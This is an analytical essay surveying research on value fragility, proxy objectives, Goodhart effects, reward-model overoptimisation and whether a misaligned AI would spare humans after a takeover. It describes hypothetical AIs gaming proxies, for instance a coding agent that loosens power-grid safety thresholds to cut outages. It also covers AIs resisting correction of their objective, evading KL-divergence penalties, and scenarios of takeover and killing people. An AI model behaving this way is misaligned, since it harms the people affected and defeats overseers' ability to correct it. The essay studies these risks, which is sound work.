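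An AI that optimises an incomplete objective pushes the factors it ignores towards their minimum values, rather than setting them at random. If one of those minimums is zero, the product falls towards zero too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model therefore gives a reason to expect the near-zero factor that a complete loss of value requires, but only if human values combine by multiplication.

As an analogy, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe people for whom everything is going well except one thing, such as chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that these people's wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, and it counts against simply adding up the parts of a life, which would let good friends and plenty of money make up for constant pain. But it is weak evidence for multiplying them, which would let one failure reduce everything to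 zero, because a life close to the median is still worth a great deal.

Many ways of valuing a state fall between the plain sum of its attributes and their product. One is the sum of the attributes' square roots, which makes the first units of each attribute matter more than later ones. If the recommender's state is valued this way, with floors at zero, the robot's final state is worth 59 per cent of the best, compared with 71 per cent for the plain sum and nothing for the product.

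Development economists have had a similar argument about the Human Development Index, with which the United Nations ranks countries by income, health and education. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) explains that the index originally took the ordinary average of its three scores, then switched in 2010 to the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same ordinary average as one with 0.7 on all three, but its geometric mean is 0.62 rather than 0.7, because strength in two areas no longer fully makes up for weakness in the third. The index's team defended the switch on these grounds in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (NYU DRI, 2010), a blog post for a development institute at New York University.

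Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, agreed that the old index had been wrong to treat its components as perfect substitutes. But he argued in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that other formulas could fix this without the new formula's drawbacks. He objected that the switch had reduced the weight on longevity, and had done so substantially in poor countries. Multiplication tends to do this because each factor's contribution depends on the level of the others, so an extra year of life adds little to the index where incomes are very low. The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends some complementarity between the dimensions in *On Human Development Indicators* (2018). He thinks it reflects the importance of balanced development and is compatible with giving priority to lives in poor countries.

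Ravallion's objection also applies to the value of the future. If that value is happiness multiplied by diversity, then making everyone much happier in a future with almost no diversity would add almost nothing. That is hard to accept, given how much those people's lives would improve. A pure product therefore probably penalizes scarcity too heavily for many of the things people value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves call it only plausible.

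Some parts of human values seem to work as multipliers. The number of lives multiplies how good each life is, at least for people who care about total welfare. Many people also think a world without conscious experience would contain nothing worth having, which makes consciousness a condition for the value of everything else. Art and sport seem to add value separately, since a world without football could still have good music. Suppose that consciousness is a condition and that nine other goods add to the total with equal weights. An AI that eliminates one of the nine loses a ninth of the value, while one that eliminates consciousness loses all of it. If human values have roughly this mixed form, an omission leads to value destruction only when the objective leaves out one of the conditions.

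### Correcting the objective

Adding attributes to the proxy can raise the final sum without protecting the attributes still left out. If the recommender's designers include three attributes instead of two, with floors at zero, the final sum rises from 14.1 to 17.3, but the fourth attribute still ends at its floor, so the product remains zero. Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that omits even one attribute.

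Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to limit side effects by having the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level, which in effect raises the floors to those levels. Designers can then choose a proxy for which every gain is a real gain in utility. If all four of the recommender's attributes start at 3, the robot reaches the state in the first row of the table, with a sum of 18.8. But if diversity and wellbeing start at 7 and use up nearly all the resources, the robot can't improve anything, because any improvement would take resources from them. The remedy also assumes that the robot can hold many attributes steady when nobody has listed them for it. Researchers have tried to approximate this by limiting how much an AI changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

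The other remedy is to let people update the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The safest choice with such a robot is never to turn it on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy.

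With an efficient robot, designers should name the attributes on which an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. When revenue is at 1 and diversity is at 7, a small amount of resources raises revenue about seven times as much as it would raise diversity. The designers can safely start with the proxy that later went wrong, provided they stop the robot or change the proxy once the attributes are equal at 5. They then get the best total, 20, instead of 14.1.

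This method can get stuck short of the best state. Suppose three attributes are at 3 and the fourth is at 8.5. All three low attributes should get more resources, but a proxy that can include only two of them lets the robot take resources from the third. Combining the remedies solves this problem. At each step, people name the attribute that most needs resources and the one that least needs them, and the robot keeps the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with diminishing returns, this process converges to the best possible state, although it requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

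Updating the proxy requires people to see the state of the world at each step, including the attributes they left out, and to know how much each now matters to them. That is reasonable to expect when they merely forgot to mention an attribute, because they may notice when it starts to disappear. But the recommender's designers left out community wellbeing because it was very hard to measure, so they might not see it fall until long after they should have changed the proxy.

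The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and must not interfere when they try to give it a new objective. But like the paperclip maximiser, it has a reason to protect its current objective.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also study an AI with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, but they allow for any kind of error in the objective. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI causes catastrophe unless its designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The conditions are demanding, because in the basic version knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, and the extended version allows people to generalise only within known groups of equally good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a flawed objective can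 still be useful if the AI optimises it only weakly and stays close to some harmless way of behaving, much as the recommender did a lot of good before it went too far.

They think that updating the objective should help, because people can react to what the AI does and the AI can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open whether updating would be enough to prevent catastrophe. In one of their hypothetical examples, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages on a power grid. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. The company could easily correct this objective if someone noticed the problem before a catastrophic blackout.

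## How strong optimisation widens a small error in an objective

The robot in the recommender example did some good before it did harm. Its objective was equally flawed throughout, and only the amount of optimisation changed. Carlsmith included the intensity of optimisation in a 2024 definition of value fragility. Under this definition, value is fragile if, when two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, we should expect a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values to be worth little by the other's.

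The definition starts from the values that agents would reach after reflection. Whether similar agents would reach the same values is a separate question. People with different temperaments and convictions might all reach the same values, and a small departure from those values could still be ruinous. Or they might reach many slightly different values, each leading to a future the others would like. Expecting an AI to reason its way to human values is therefore a claim about reflection, and is different from denying fragility by saying that a near miss would be good enough.

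Value fragility does not hold for some pairs of values. A paperclip maximiser's ideal future would fully satisfy an agent that wants at least one paperclip, though the maximiser would find a future with one paperclip almost worthless. People who care mainly about preventing suffering might not mind a universe of paperclips, since nothing in it would suffer.

### How much optimisation it takes

Value fragility is a claim about small differences in values, but a paperclip maximiser's values are very far from humanity's. Even weak optimisation leads the two to different outcomes, since people who pursue their goals at an ordinary pace make few paperclips, and a weakly optimising paperclip maximiser makes little that people want. Carlsmith's other example is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean, which is closer to what developers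 are trying to build.

Suppose an AI's values are similar to ours, but its idea of honesty rules out only false statements and permits true ones that mislead. If someone asks it to summarise a contract, it will probably do what an honest assistant would do. If someone asks it to win a referendum, and it can compare millions of possible campaigns, the best one by its standards may consist entirely of true sentences that leave the public with a false belief. The AI's values are the same in both cases, but the second task gives it many more chances to find an option that it considers honest and we don't. Carlsmith thinks some degree of extremity is needed when values are this similar, and regards how much as an open question.

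Image classifiers offer some reassurance. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that they may be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in their training, although they misread certain doctored pictures that would not fool a person. The same essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power. The comparison with image classifiers also has the same weakness as the one with face generators, because an AI that searches for whatever scores highest on a learned objective may find such errors on its own.

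### When a proxy stops tracking the true objective

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Extremal Goodhart is the version in which a proxy tracks the true objective in familiar cases but not at the extremes. For example, more fertiliser generally means more wheat across the amounts that farmers normally use. A system that maximised fertiliser as a proxy for wheat would raise the harvest at first and then kill the crop.

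Carlsmith describes how strong optimisation could make value fragile. Two objectives may agree well over the possibilities people usually consider, but a very powerful AI searches a much larger space, where they may stop agreeing. If they do, a top score on the slightly wrong objective is no evidence of a high score on the right one. We should then expect the winning outcome to be worth about as much as an outcome picked at random, which for most people means a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it leaves out when and why the objectives stop agreeing.

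If the proxy is close to the true objective everywhere, strong optimisation cannot lead to an outcome much worse than the best possible. Suppose that both run from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.05. The proxy can overrate the outcome it scores highest by at most 0.05 and underrate the truly best outcome by at most 0.05, so the AI's choice is within 0.1 of the best possible, however hard it searches. The danger is a large error on some outcomes, which may not show up in an average over ordinary cases.

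Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that pass a test of similarity to the true objective. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The AI's objective matches theirs on the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so the AI chooses the crash. Thirty switches would have more than a billion settings, so an objective could be wrong about just one of them, pass nearly any test, and still lead the AI to choose that setting.

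Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously. An objective passes their test if the probability that it differs from the true objective by more than a set tolerance on a randomly sampled state is below a set limit. However strict the test, some objective passes it and leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct one by adding a spike to the true objective at the worst state, too thin for random sampling to detect reliably. A result for worlds with finitely many states is more encouraging. If people regard a tenth of all states as perfect, an objective guarantees the worst outcome only if it misjudges every perfect state and also overrates the worst one, so it must be wrong about more than a tenth of all states.

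An objective can include everything people care about and still go wrong by weighting those things badly. The theorems about omitted attributes do not cover this case. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but reduce the number of meals. For every efficient compromise between the two goods, some objective that always prefers more of each ranks that compromise first. These compromises include serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction altogether, so an AI that values both goods but trades them off at the wrong rate could choose that extreme.

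These results show that bad objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call the spiked objective unnatural and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective. Assuming that simpler objectives are more likely doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the work, they accept that a guarantee of closeness everywhere would exclude the worst objectives, but they doubt that anyone could give one, because a change in one tiny region can break it.

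### Why the tails of the error matter

A simple model makes the effect of optimisation measurable. Each option has a true value and a score, and the score is the true value plus an independent error:

score = true value + error

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the mildest problem in this model "regressional Goodhart". Choosing the option with the highest score favours both high value and errors that happen to raise the score, so the chosen option's value will usually be lower than its score.

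Suppose first that true value and error both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any high score is then true value and half is error. The option with the highest score still has, on average, about 71 per cent (1/√2) of the true value of the best option available. This share is the same for a hundred options or a billion, so searching more options always helps.

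The result changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. With normally distributed errors, a score of 10 is more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an error of 10 alone. Heavy tails make a single large error the more likely explanation, so we can infer almost nothing about the option's true value from its score.

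The table gives the average true value of an option chosen at random from those with the highest scores. Zero is the average true value of all options. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example that resembles a bell curve near the middle.

| Chosen from the options with the highest scores | Score with no error | Score with normal error | Score with heavy-tailed error |
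|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.64 |
| Top thousandth | 3.37 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| Top millionth | 4.95 | 3.50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, stronger selection helps at first and then hurts. The top tenth is better than the top half, but the top millionth is barely better than a random pick. The heavy-tailed error is larger overall than the normal one, but this does not explain the collapse, because a normal error with the same standard deviation would still preserve 50 per cent of the attainable value in every row.

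*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent of true value and has light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, then raising the required score raises true value without limit. If the error's tails are heavy and sufficiently heavier than those of true value, then true value falls back to the average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post about the same mathematics, concludes that with light-tailed errors "you can go full speed ahead".

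Independence is a strong assumption, however. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre options, those within one standard deviation of the average, are scored with error, and that error is normally distributed with a mean of zero. As the required score rises, nearly all the options that reach it are mediocre ones with large errors, because such errors are more common than options good enough to reach it without error.

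How bad it is to fall back to the average depends on which options the average covers. If they are the answers a language model would ordinarily write, an average answer is harmless and the optimisation has achieved nothing. If they are all the ways of arranging the matter in a galaxy, the average is worthless by nearly everyone's standards. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but only the second supports a claim about value destruction.

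### Measurements on language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second AI system that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, so researchers can watch what happens as training optimises it.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They scored tens of thousands of pieces of text and found that the rewards mostly followed something close to a bell curve. They also searched for text with extreme scores but found only modest ones. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the researchers could not search every possible text, and better reward models might behave differently.

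Light tails have not prevented overoptimisation. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller proxies on its choices. As they optimised against a proxy, the stand-in's rating of the answers rose at first but eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality, since text that exploits a flaw in the reward model may be bad for the same reason it exploits the flaw.

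In more recent work, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. They prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among the possible answers, and K measures how far training may move the AI's behaviour from where it started. M is the number of comparisons in the feedback, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and more feedback can raise it only very slowly. If p were 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only about 40 per cent.

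Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true reward. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It gives an upper limit on gains, so it does not imply that more optimisation will do harm. Under the formula, a developer who wants to benefit from moving an AI twice as far from familiar behaviour needs roughly the square of the original number of comparisons.

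Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a proxy's accuracy on ordinary cases can be a poor guide to what happens under optimisation. They trained AI judges to choose the better of two stories, some by writing out their reasoning first and others by giving only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train story-writing models. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained by the less accurate, verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge.

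One model that learned from a reasoning judge specially trained to judge stories peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the main training run. A model that learned from an otherwise identical judge without that training finished higher, at 542. The extra training had made the judge more accurate and for a while led to better stories, but the advantage disappeared as optimisation continued.

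The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge was also an AI, and it matched readers' votes on only 79 per cent of the story pairs held back for testing. A limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the hope that a proxy which does well on a fixed test will keep doing well as the AI moves away from the tested cases. None of these experiments comes close to destroying value, because optimising a story too hard only produces a bad story.

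### The 2026 catastrophe theorem

Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to judge the performance of an AI that can reshape its surroundings. One, the "contemporary value", is the best expected result from behaviour chosen with no information about the world or what the designers want. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, so the designers keep roughly what they already had.

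The "primordial value" is the best expected result when somebody chooses an objective with equally little information and a highly capable AI then maximises it. If the same robot had superhuman intelligence and a random network that assigned a reward to each camera image, it would do all it could to bring about the highest-scoring images. This would change the world, perhaps until it looked nothing like ours, whereas acting at random leaves the world much as it is.

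True value ranges from −1 to 1 in the model. Marklund and colleagues focus on cases where the contemporary value is well above zero and the primordial value is close to zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two values, which must exceed the primordial value by at least half a standard deviation. Catastrophe in this sense means a world worth almost nothing. An AI that tried to minimise the true objective would usually do far worse.

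The theorem applies to an AI that knows its environment and fully maximises an objective fixed in advance. It also assumes that the value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcomes the AI can bring about gives no clue to which ones are good. To keep expected value above the threshold, the objective must then contain at least this much information about what the designers want:

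information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

Attainability is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried. It is calculated for the most attainable outcome and averaged over the environments the AI might face. D grows as the threshold rises and as the primordial value approaches zero.

For simplicity, suppose that every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. One can then sort the outcomes into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be within the AI's reach, and the designers cannot know which. With a threshold of 0.5, the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in at least half of the groups. It therefore has to identify a safe outcome in an enormous number of possible situations, and each identification takes more information if safe outcomes are rarer.

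How demanding this is depends on how rare they are. The figures below use the same threshold and attainability.

| Safe outcomes are one in | Value of D | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of 1,000 | About 500 bits | About 60 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of 8 trillion | About 4 trillion bits | About 500 million terabytes |

The amount of information in the first row would fit on a memory stick, but nobody could supply the amount in the last. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount needed is prohibitive because they assume that specifying one outcome, such as the complete record of everything a coding agent will observe, takes terabytes. But picking out some safe outcome can take far less information than describing an outcome completely. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough, however long the records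 were. Safe outcomes may well be extremely rare, but the length of a complete description does not show that they are.

The multiplier of a billion is also open to doubt. The extended theorem groups outcomes of equal value, and the multiplier depends on the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes are often attainable together or not at all, in which case grouping them makes little difference. But people also judge futures by broad features, and some of these are nearly always attainable. If "the power grid keeps running much as it does today" describes one group, the chance of reaching it is close to one and the multiplier disappears. An AI that ranked this group first would be safe but not very useful. Designers who want something better than the present would still need the AI to judge unfamiliar outcomes.

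Assuming that attainable outcomes are no guide to good ones also discards information. People have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so an AI could learn something about their preferences from the fact that bridges stand and hospitals have electricity. The theorem is best read as an account of what would make a fixed objective disastrous, and it doesn't establish how closely the real world fits its assumptions.

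Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about weak optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an AI that starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed ways of behaving and shifts towards those that its objective favours, with a penalty for moving too far. However little information the designers supply, some objective containing no more than that amount will lead the AI to do better than the contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure, provided that some of the starting behaviours turn out better than others. The guaranteed improvement might be tiny, and designers would still have to find the right pressure.

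### AIs that do not maximise

Designers don't have to build the kind of AI that the catastrophe theorem describes. They can correct its objective as it works, as with the recommender, or reward actions instead of outcomes, for example by training an AI to imitate people. An imitator has less reason to search for strange ways of raising a score. But imitation alone would give up part of the appeal of outcome-based objectives, which is that designers could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves.

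The theorem also fits present systems imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and that the frozen system may not explicitly maximise anything when people use it. It might still behave as though it did, and they leave open when such a system would be safe. Carlsmith doubts that nearly every sophisticated agent will end up maximising a single utility function.

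Researchers have also tried to design AIs that optimise only mildly. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions instead of taking the best. Cross and colleagues favour such designs, partly because they might be easier to redirect after a mistake than a maximiser, which might try to get round the correction.

The rows of the earlier table describe quantilisers of increasing strength. With heavy-tailed errors, one that picks from the top tenth achieves 0.93, about thirty times as much as one that picks from the top millionth. Accepting any option above a threshold is therefore not enough. Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy tails applies to an agent that does exactly this, and the agent gains almost nothing if the threshold is very high.

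A quantiliser limits how much more likely a disaster becomes. If it picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of options, no action can be more than ten times as likely as it was among the original options. If one in a million of the plans people would ordinarily consider is disastrous, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan each time it makes a decision. This limit holds however badly the score misjudges those plans. But the risk is low only if nearly all the original options are safe, and an AI that makes millions of decisions could still cause several disasters.

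Penalties for moving away from familiar behaviour are the more common method, and Goldilocks' Law relies on one. The usual penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the AI's actions have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. An AI can behave normally almost all the time and occasionally do something with an enormous score. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the measured change in its behaviour is almost zero, and its true performance may be no better than before. The reward models they examined did not have this weakness, because the highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it even one time in a hundred would have brought a large penalty and very little reward.

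Mild optimisation sacrifices some of the available gain if the proxy is better than its designers feared. With normal errors, picking from the top tenth achieves 1.24, while picking from the top millionth would achieve 3.50, so nearly two thirds of the gain is lost. A developer facing competitors would be tempted to push further and would struggle to know when to stop, because the extreme errors that would show whether the proxy is as bad as feared are rare in any sample the developer can check.

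## When an AI shares part of human values: small concessions and outcomes worse than nothing

Mild optimisation would protect people by limiting how hard an AI pursues a flawed objective. Another hope is that an AI could pursue its objective without limit and still leave people something, because its many goals include people doing well. Even a tiny share of the universe would give people far more resources than they have now. The reachable part contains at least several billion galaxies, so a billionth of it is a few galaxies, each with roughly a hundred billion stars.

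### What a small weight buys

Suppose an AI controls everything and cares about two things, paperclips and people. It gives people a weight w of one in a billion and gives paperclips the rest. It chooses x, the share of all resources that goes to people.

If both concerns are linear, each further unit of resources counts for as much as the last, and the AI maximises

(1 − w)(1 − x) + wx

If the AI moves a unit from paperclips to people, it loses almost a whole unit of satisfaction and gains a billionth of one. It therefore gives people nothing, and would still give them nothing if their weight in its objective were 49 per cent.

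If both concerns are logarithmic, each doubling of the resources devoted to a concern adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the AI maximises

(1 − w) log(1 − x) + w log x

The AI stops moving resources when the last unit counts equally on both sides. This happens when w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), so x = w and people's share equals their weight. Square roots fall between the two cases and give shares proportional to the squares of the weights. The table assumes four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each.

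| Both concerns are | People's share at a weight of one in a hundred | People's share at a weight of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | Nothing |
| Square root | About one part in 10,000 | One part in a billion billion (400 stars) |
| Logarithmic | One part in 100 | One part in a billion (four galaxies) |

An AI may have some wants with diminishing returns and others without. Yudkowsky expects that if training produces an AI with a hundred separate wants, at least one of them will be insatiable. Suppose that an AI's utility is linear in the resources it spends on paperclips and logarithmic in the resources it gives to people. If it has R units of resources and gives y of them to people, it maximises (R − y) + k log y, where k is the strength of its concern for people, and the best choice is y = k. People get a fixed amount, however large R becomes. An insatiable want therefore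 explains why an AI would take the galaxies, but doesn't imply that people would get nothing. They would survive if k units were enough to keep them alive.

Diminishing returns would also make an AI easier to bargain with. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that such an AI may prefer a modest, certain offer to a risky attempt at takeover.

### The price of sparing people

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would not leave a gap for Earth just because it would lose little light by doing so. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and some people infer that the AI would give up that much. Yudkowsky compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, to send you $77 because the sum is trivial to him.

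Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that how little energy people need matters only to an AI that wants them to live. He adds that for such an AI, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and everyone alive could run on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected to the comparison. One noted that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. Another compared people to the founder of a firm that made $77 a year, who lost it to Arnault in a hostile takeover and now asks for that amount to live on, not as a gift. Most people would sympathise with the founder, but an AI might not think it owed anything to those it had displaced.

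The main loss to an AI from keeping people alive may be time rather than sunlight, according to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The AI would have to expand its industry without boiling the oceans, or build shelters first. This would probably delay it by less than a month, and it would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Storing people as digital copies of their brains might take only a trillionth of those resources.

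Whether an AI would make this concession depends on how it measures its concern for people. A reader of the Redwood post imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars. It would therefore give up a whole solar system to spare them, but would never give them a star they could survive without. Yet if sparing them meant giving up even a ten-billionth of the reachable universe's four billion galaxies, or about 40 billion stars, this AI would kill everyone. It would spare people only if that took less than about one part in 50 trillion of the reachable universe.

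Redwood Research also lists reasons why an AI might not act on a concern strong enough to justify the concession. It might be impatient enough that a month's delay matters a great deal. It might be racing other AIs. Or it might never get round to it, since people and organisations seldom handle very small priorities well when these are unrelated to their main business.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

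Nate Soares wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) for people who ask why an AI should have human values in particular. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds but expects that AIs won't want one. People may be fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her fond of them.

Christiano accepted this in the comments but objected to another idea he found in the post, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. His objection concerned a very small amount of what he called kindness, meaning concern for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. People kill cows when this serves their other goals, but he thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting weaker creatures. He found it strange to be confident that AIs would spend less than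 a trillionth when the only intelligent species anyone has observed would spend at least a million times that much.

Christiano had several reasons to expect some kindness in AIs. If a mind's preferences are a jumble of many parts, there are many chances for one to be kind. Training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose a concern so slight that it hardly affects behaviour. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for at least appearing kind. Yudkowsky had explained human kindness as the result of a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. Christiano replied that a long list of accidents suggests that kindness has many possible causes, so other minds will probably have a few causes of their own.

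Soares doubted that people are kind in the way Christiano's argument required. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. In his view, an AI would likewise have its own ideas about what people should become. Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary decency, because most people who learned that a creature hated their help would try something else. Soares answered that the creatures might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

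The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep people and change them to suit itself instead of killing them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He also thought that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if nobody died.

Christiano has the better case that slight kindness could arise, because Soares's position requires great confidence about minds nobody has built. But human behavior suggests that slight kindness can still lead to bad outcomes. People spend money on animal welfare and also keep billions of animals in factory farms, so a weak concern for a creature can coexist with a strong interest in using it. People's treatment of animals is also limited evidence, because it is a single example from a species that evolved in small groups where kindness was often an advantage.

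An AI's slight dislike of people could matter as much as slight kindness. A comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a powerful AI would gain or lose so little by killing people that even a tiny preference about them, in either direction, would decide whether it did. Another participant in the debate with Christiano asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to protecting the weak might not give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano thought this less likely, because training often rewards kindness but doesn't reward spite.

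### Care that goes wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares replied at greater length in 2025, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with part of human values differs from an AI with all of human values at a low weight. The logarithmic AI in the table is the second kind. It cares about people in the way they would want, but only a little. An AI that had picked up fragments of human values would use its billionth for something else.

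Suppose the AI picked up a wish for free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish with no safeguards, and humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might govern by the values of the 2020s forever, however much people came to regret them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations. They expect that an AI would not even come to care in any of these ways.

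In each case the AI acts on its own reading of a phrase and never checks with the people concerned. An AI that asked them first and accepted their refusals would avoid most of these outcomes. One that left people alone with what they already have would also avoid many of them. The examples show that caring about a word is not enough, but they do not show that acceptable forms of care are rare. However, the AI would have to acquire asking first and leaving people alone as additional values. Leaving people alone can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that moves everyone into a simulation and withdraws, after which the first person to master the controls rules the simulation permanently.

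They also point out that the allocation problem omits conflicts between concerns about the same people. An AI can give paperclips and people separate galaxies, but it can't resolve these conflicts by dividing up resources. Suppose it gives a weight of a billionth to the eight billion existing people living as they choose, and a weight of a millionth to those same people being cheerful and grateful, because cheerful, grateful users were common in its training. It can't both leave them as they are and rewire them. It would probably rewire them, since that concern has more weight, even though it has ample resources for both. It could satisfy both concerns only if the second were for such people to exist somewhere, because it could then create new people and leave the present ones alone.

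Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human conservation. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, so their wish to preserve nature would not protect those mosquitoes.

### Survival and the rest of the future

Estimates of how many people would survive an AI takeover are a poor guide to how much value would remain. Redwood Research guesses that, if misaligned AIs took effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. Most of the rest comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that want to do something fatal to people. "Death" here includes being changed without consent into someone very different.

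The estimate for industrial expansion assumes an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might care about people itself, or it might expect a reward from some other civilisation that did. These figures are rough, and a reader who accepted the reasoning about what keeping people alive would require, but gave the motive only a 10 to 15 per cent chance, would reach a far more pessimistic estimate.

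Even in the futures where everyone lives, humanity loses control of nearly everything. If humanity keeps a billionth of the reachable universe, and value is proportional to resources, it gets a billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a cosmic tragedy, with people confined to a "terrarium" when they could have spread across the stars. But someone who mainly wants a long and happy life for herself and the people she knows would lose almost nothing, because a few galaxies could provide all of that.

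By the gamble test, a future worth a billionth of the best one is no better than a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. Hardly anyone would give up the few galaxies to take that gamble. This suggests that most people's concern for the future has steeply diminishing returns, so by their own standards survival would preserve much more than a billionth of the best future's value. But this reasoning applies only to the part of the future that people keep.

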